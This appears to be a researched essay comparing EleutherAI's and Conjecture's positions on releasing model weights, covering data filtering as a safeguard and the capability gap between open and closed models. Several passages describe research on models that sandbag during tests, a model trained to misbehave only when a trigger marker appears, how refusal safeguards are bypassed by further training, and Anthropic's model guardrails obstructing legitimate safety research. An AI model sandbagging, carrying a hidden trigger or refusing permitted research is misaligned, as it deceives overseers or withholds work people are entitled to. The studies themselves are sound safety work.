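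Black was also joint first author, with Sharkey, of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). It addresses the problem that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Black, Sharkey and colleagues propose studying regions called polytopes instead. Within each polytope the same neurons are switched on, so the network's calculation is linear and easier to analyse.

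The experiments used InceptionV1, an image classifier, and versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. Others had released these models, so the work depended on open weights even though Conjecture kept its own models private by default. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)*, an index of posts about the company, also lists a post by Millidge and Black on interpreting the weight matrices of transformers. Research like this shows that Black continued to benefit from open models, but not which models he thought people should release.

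Black later joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says in its profile of Black that he builds tests of AI agents' autonomy and that his interests include the science of such tests and resilience to AI risks. Neither that profile nor the institute's page on Black includes his opinion on open weights.

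In December 2025, Taylor, Black and eleven colleagues from the institute and two partner organisations published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They openly released the models they had adapted from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to study AI systems that hide their abilities during tests. Llama's weights were already available to download, and the team had adapted it for safety research rather than to advance the frontier, so someone could approve of this release while opposing the release of a new frontier model.

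## EleutherAI's continued openness and where the two approaches part

EleutherAI kept working openly after its departing founders turned to secrecy. In the year that Conjecture announced its rule, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI: Going Beyond "Open Science"*, defended the group's practice of doing almost all of its research in public, which went further than releasing finished models. Anyone could join the Discord server, watch others plan a project and start contributing. Apart from a few private channels for running the server, every conversation was "public-by-default". Gao, the third founder, was one of the paper's five authors.

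The phrase is almost the reverse of Conjecture's "non-disclosure-by-default", but it applied to conversations, so a member could discuss a new training method with strangers at any time. Phang and colleagues said the group still gave "serious consideration" to decisions about major releases, and they referred readers to the 2021 essay and the GPT-NeoX-20B paper.

Phang and colleagues thought the benefits of the practice outweighed its drawbacks. People with little background in computer science had become core contributors within weeks, and members freely shared negative results, which more traditional labs often don't. But volunteers drifted away from projects, and better-funded groups could take an idea and publish it first. Phang and colleagues also accepted that some dual-use information should stay private, but nobody could vet a live conversation, so they relied on community norms.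 Leahy had cited this as a limitation of EleutherAI when explaining Conjecture's policy.

In 2023 Biderman, by then EleutherAI's executive director, argued for openness in a statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings between senators and people with a stake in AI. One section of the statement, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, is headed "Closed Models are not Safe: Their Dangers are Just Hidden". She argued that the safety filters on commercial models did more to make a model look safe than to make it safe, and that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested a model's limits. Anyone could search the training data of an EleutherAI model to see whether the model was repeating something or making it up.

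In 2022, Black and colleagues had argued for releasing a large model because they feared catastrophe and wanted alignment researchers to have one before it was too late. Biderman called AI safety "a real and pressing issue" but spent more of her statement on innovation, access and accountability, perhaps because she was asking Congress for research funding and clearer copyright law.

EleutherAI is now a non-profit research institute with 15 full- and part-time staff. It describes large AI models as "both highly promising and potentially dangerous", and believes that the employees of a few profit-seeking companies should not be the only people who decide the models' future.

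### Releases since 2022

Once other organisations began to publish large models, EleutherAI put more of its effort into studying them. In 2023 it released its Pythia models with checkpoints and a record of the order of each model's training data. Black had asked for much the same thing in a Conjecture post he co-wrote in November 2022. There is no known comment from him on Pythia.

EleutherAI's largest recent release is a dataset it built with several universities and companies. Its original dataset, the Pile, contained copyrighted text, and rights holders used US copyright law to have copies taken down. In June 2025, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues released *The Common Pile v0.1*, eight terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The 30 sources include research papers, government documents, old books, computer code and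 transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. The team left out some well-known collections because it was not confident that the real copyright holders had granted the licences.

The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the data to show that it was good enough, and published the weights, checkpoints and code. Kandpal and colleagues found that both performed about as well as models trained with similar computing power on unlicensed text, such as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2. The Llama models date from 2023, so the team's models were far behind the frontier.

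This kind of openness is now rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Biderman had told the senators that developers withhold this information because revealing it exposes them to legal trouble, and that every month she heard from another organisation that wanted to be more open but didn't dare.

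In August 2025, after the Common Pile, EleutherAI released a set of models trained on filtered data, which it built with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to study safeguards. It also runs an accelerator programme with the safety organisation FAR.AI for research on making open-weight models safer during their initial training.

### Whether alignment research needs open weights

Conjecture also accepted that some alignment research needs weights, so the disagreement is over whether outsiders should have them. Recent work supports EleutherAI's position. Kyle O'Brien, who co-led the 2025 study of filtered data, has since helped to set up Geodesic Research, a small non-profit lab in Cambridge. He and his colleagues further trained Nemotron, an open Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, on invented documents about AIs that misbehave only when a marker in the text switches on a special mode.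 They report that they could confine the misbehaviour to that mode. A lab of that size could hardly have trained such a model from scratch, and a commercial API is unlikely to allow such extensive changes to the weights. The study of AI systems that hide their abilities, which Black co-wrote at AISI, also started with someone else's open model.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is mostly about the dangers of open models, which makes it useful evidence of their benefits. The institute lists safety research among those benefits and says that some of its own work requires access to weights.

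Depending on a closed model can also hinder safety research. O'Brien wrote that, while doing his own safety research, he had begun to run into the guardrails on AI research in Fable, Anthropic's leading public model. Anthropic presumably intends these restrictions for people doing more dangerous work.

None of this proves that the weights have to be public, because developers can give trusted outsiders more access than they give customers. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), for example, AISI tested two closed OpenAI models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off. But a government institute has bargaining power that a small charity lacks, and even this access may not have included the weights.

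A trial could help settle how much alignment research depends on the public release of model weights. A leading company could let a varied group of vetted researchers work on its premises with the weights of a closed model, and see how many of the studies that people now do on open models they could have done there. If they could have done nearly all of them, public release is mainly a convenience for alignment research, unless the vetting excludes people like the volunteers who built EleutherAI.

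### Whether releases speed up AI

Black and his co-authors had argued that their release would do little to speed up AI. Biderman's statement to the Senate is in tension with this claim. She said that open researchers had always been the "core innovation engine" of AI, and that the key components of every large language model came from openly published work. Phang and colleagues also saw a benefit of working in public in letting people build on each other's ideas "at an accelerated pace". Anyone who fears that AI is advancing too fast could cite both passages as arguments for secrecy.

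However, Biderman's examples are mostly methods, such as the transformer and ways of training it more efficiently. They support Conjecture's worry about spreading ideas, but are less relevant to what happens when someone publishes the weights of a model built by familiar methods.

An email that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent to the board on 1 October 2022 is more direct evidence about weights. It came to light in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a passage from it on his blog. In that passage, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and doing so soon, before the image-model company Stability AI or someone else did. He thought this would "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it harder for new projects to raise money.

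If Altman was right, publishing a model can slow some developers down, because investors won't fund something people can already download. OpenAI released no new open-weight language model until August 2025, so nobody tested his prediction at the time. His reasoning was about a release by the market leader, and OpenAI would have benefited most from having fewer competitors.

The email also exposes a gap in the 2022 argument. Black and his co-authors considered what leading companies could learn from an open model, but not how those companies might react to one. Altman evidently had nothing to learn from a copy of GPT-3, but the prospect of one was enough for him to propose changing OpenAI's plans. A release can therefore affect competition among leading companies even if it teaches them nothing. Altman did not mention EleutherAI in the passage.

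There is also some reason to think that knowledge flows mainly in the other direction. O'Brien had the impression that the developers of several recent open models relied heavily on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Such a model is more likely to follow the frontier than to advance it. Finding out how much leading companies take from open releases would require their internal records, which they have little reason to publish, and Altman's email became public only because of a lawsuit.

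### Safeguards that survive release

In 2022, the case for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B relied on the model being too weak to do much harm. EleutherAI has since looked for ways to make stronger open models safe. Its blog post *Deep Ignorance* explains that safeguards become more important as open models approach the frontier, and that most existing safeguards were designed for APIs and are trivial to bypass once people have the weights.

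The usual approach is to train a model on everything and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, and a modest amount of further training can bring it back. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford tried to stop the model from acquiring that knowledge. Black was not an author of the paper.

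They chose biology that might help someone make a weapon. To avoid testing for dangerous knowledge, they tested for harmless knowledge that tends to go with it. A program searched the training data for suspicious terms and passed about 92% of the documents without further checks. In the less strict version of the filter, a small language model then examined some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The stricter version removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

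The team then trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). One was trained on the unfiltered data for comparison. The standard test was flawed because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that didn't present the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no noticeable decline in general knowledge or common sense.

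The filtered models also resisted attempts to train the knowledge back into them, withstanding up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on unrelated text, which ordinary users do routinely, did not undo the effects of filtering but quickly undid those of the main rival method.

However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for example through a search tool. Adding a second safeguard helped with this, but no combination the team tried withstood every attack. The team also tried teaching the models false biology, but this didn't work and often raised their test scores. The models were small, and the team had not tried to make them competitive, so it is unclear whether a much larger model could work out the missing facts from the remaining data.

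Even if filtering works at scale, it helps against only some kinds of misuse. It can remove specialised facts, but propaganda requires only fluent prose, and much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at programming. Filtering also doesn't address Conjecture's main concern, because a model trained without information about viruses could bring AGI closer as much as any other.

Biderman's complaint that closed models have poor safeguards is fair, but their developers can at least monitor use, ban people and repair failed safeguards. AISI points out that releasing the weights gives up these options for good, and its testers found that the safeguards on the open models they examined in 2026 hardly hindered them. O'Brien has said that he hasn't seen much about data filtering from the companies that make open models. A convincing test would apply data filtering to a model near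 the frontier and have specialists check, under secure conditions, whether the filtered version gives a novice any real help.

### How far behind an open model must be

The gap between open and closed models is much smaller than it was when GPT-NeoX-20B came out. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took open models' scores on a general index of ability and found when a publicly available closed model had first matched each one. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A Claude model had reached the same score 93 days earlier, which was 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gaps could be larger.

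Other estimates differ somewhat. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the smaller figures may understate the gap.

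In cybersecurity, the gap between open and closed models is wider than the one Raschka describes. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier, though some of the scores came from only a few tests. In July, AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

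The 2022 argument is harder to apply to models like these. The leading companies still have little to gain from Kimi K3.1 Pro, because they have better models. But in the ranking that Mozilla reproduced for 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Almost every other developer would gain by downloading one of those open models, whereas in 2022 several companies already had private models far stronger than GPT-NeoX-20B.

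Leahy's point about GPT-3's harmless record applies even less well to Kimi K3.1 Pro. When its weights came out, the first public model to match it had been available for only two months, and only through a company that could monitor users. How people behaved under those conditions is a poor guide to what they would do with their own copy.

A lag of several months also doesn't indicate what the trailing model can do. In Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), an Epoch AI study, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on Firefox, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Better closed models had existed for months by then, but that would not have helped anyone whose browser was out of date.

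People still disagree about whether abilities like this lead to serious harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his claim that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking skills had caused alarm that April, had become public. He judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and more than a month after its release he had seen little public evidence of a change. A wave of serious software vulnerabilities followed in October. Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. His best argument is that an attacker needs much more than a software flaw, because someone still has to lure the victims and avoid being caught.

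AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similarly capable model. On this view, the gap is long enough if the fixes are finished by the time the open model arrives, so the length needed depends on the danger. A few months might be enough to fix a browser, but hospitals and power companies replace their software much more slowly, and there is no equivalent of a software patch to protect people from a new virus.

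AISI reported on 1 December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and its successor had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model had never done so. If open models keep trailing closed ones by six or seven months in cybersecurity, anyone will be able to download a model with that ability in 2027. A sharp rise in serious attacks after that would show that the months of warning were not enough, while the absence of one would strengthen the case for releasing trailing models.

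The 2022 argument still applies to EleutherAI's own recent models because they are small and years behind the frontier. It is harder to apply to models from companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon. None of those models surpassed the state of the art, so all of them would have met the limit Leahy described for EleutherAI in 2022.
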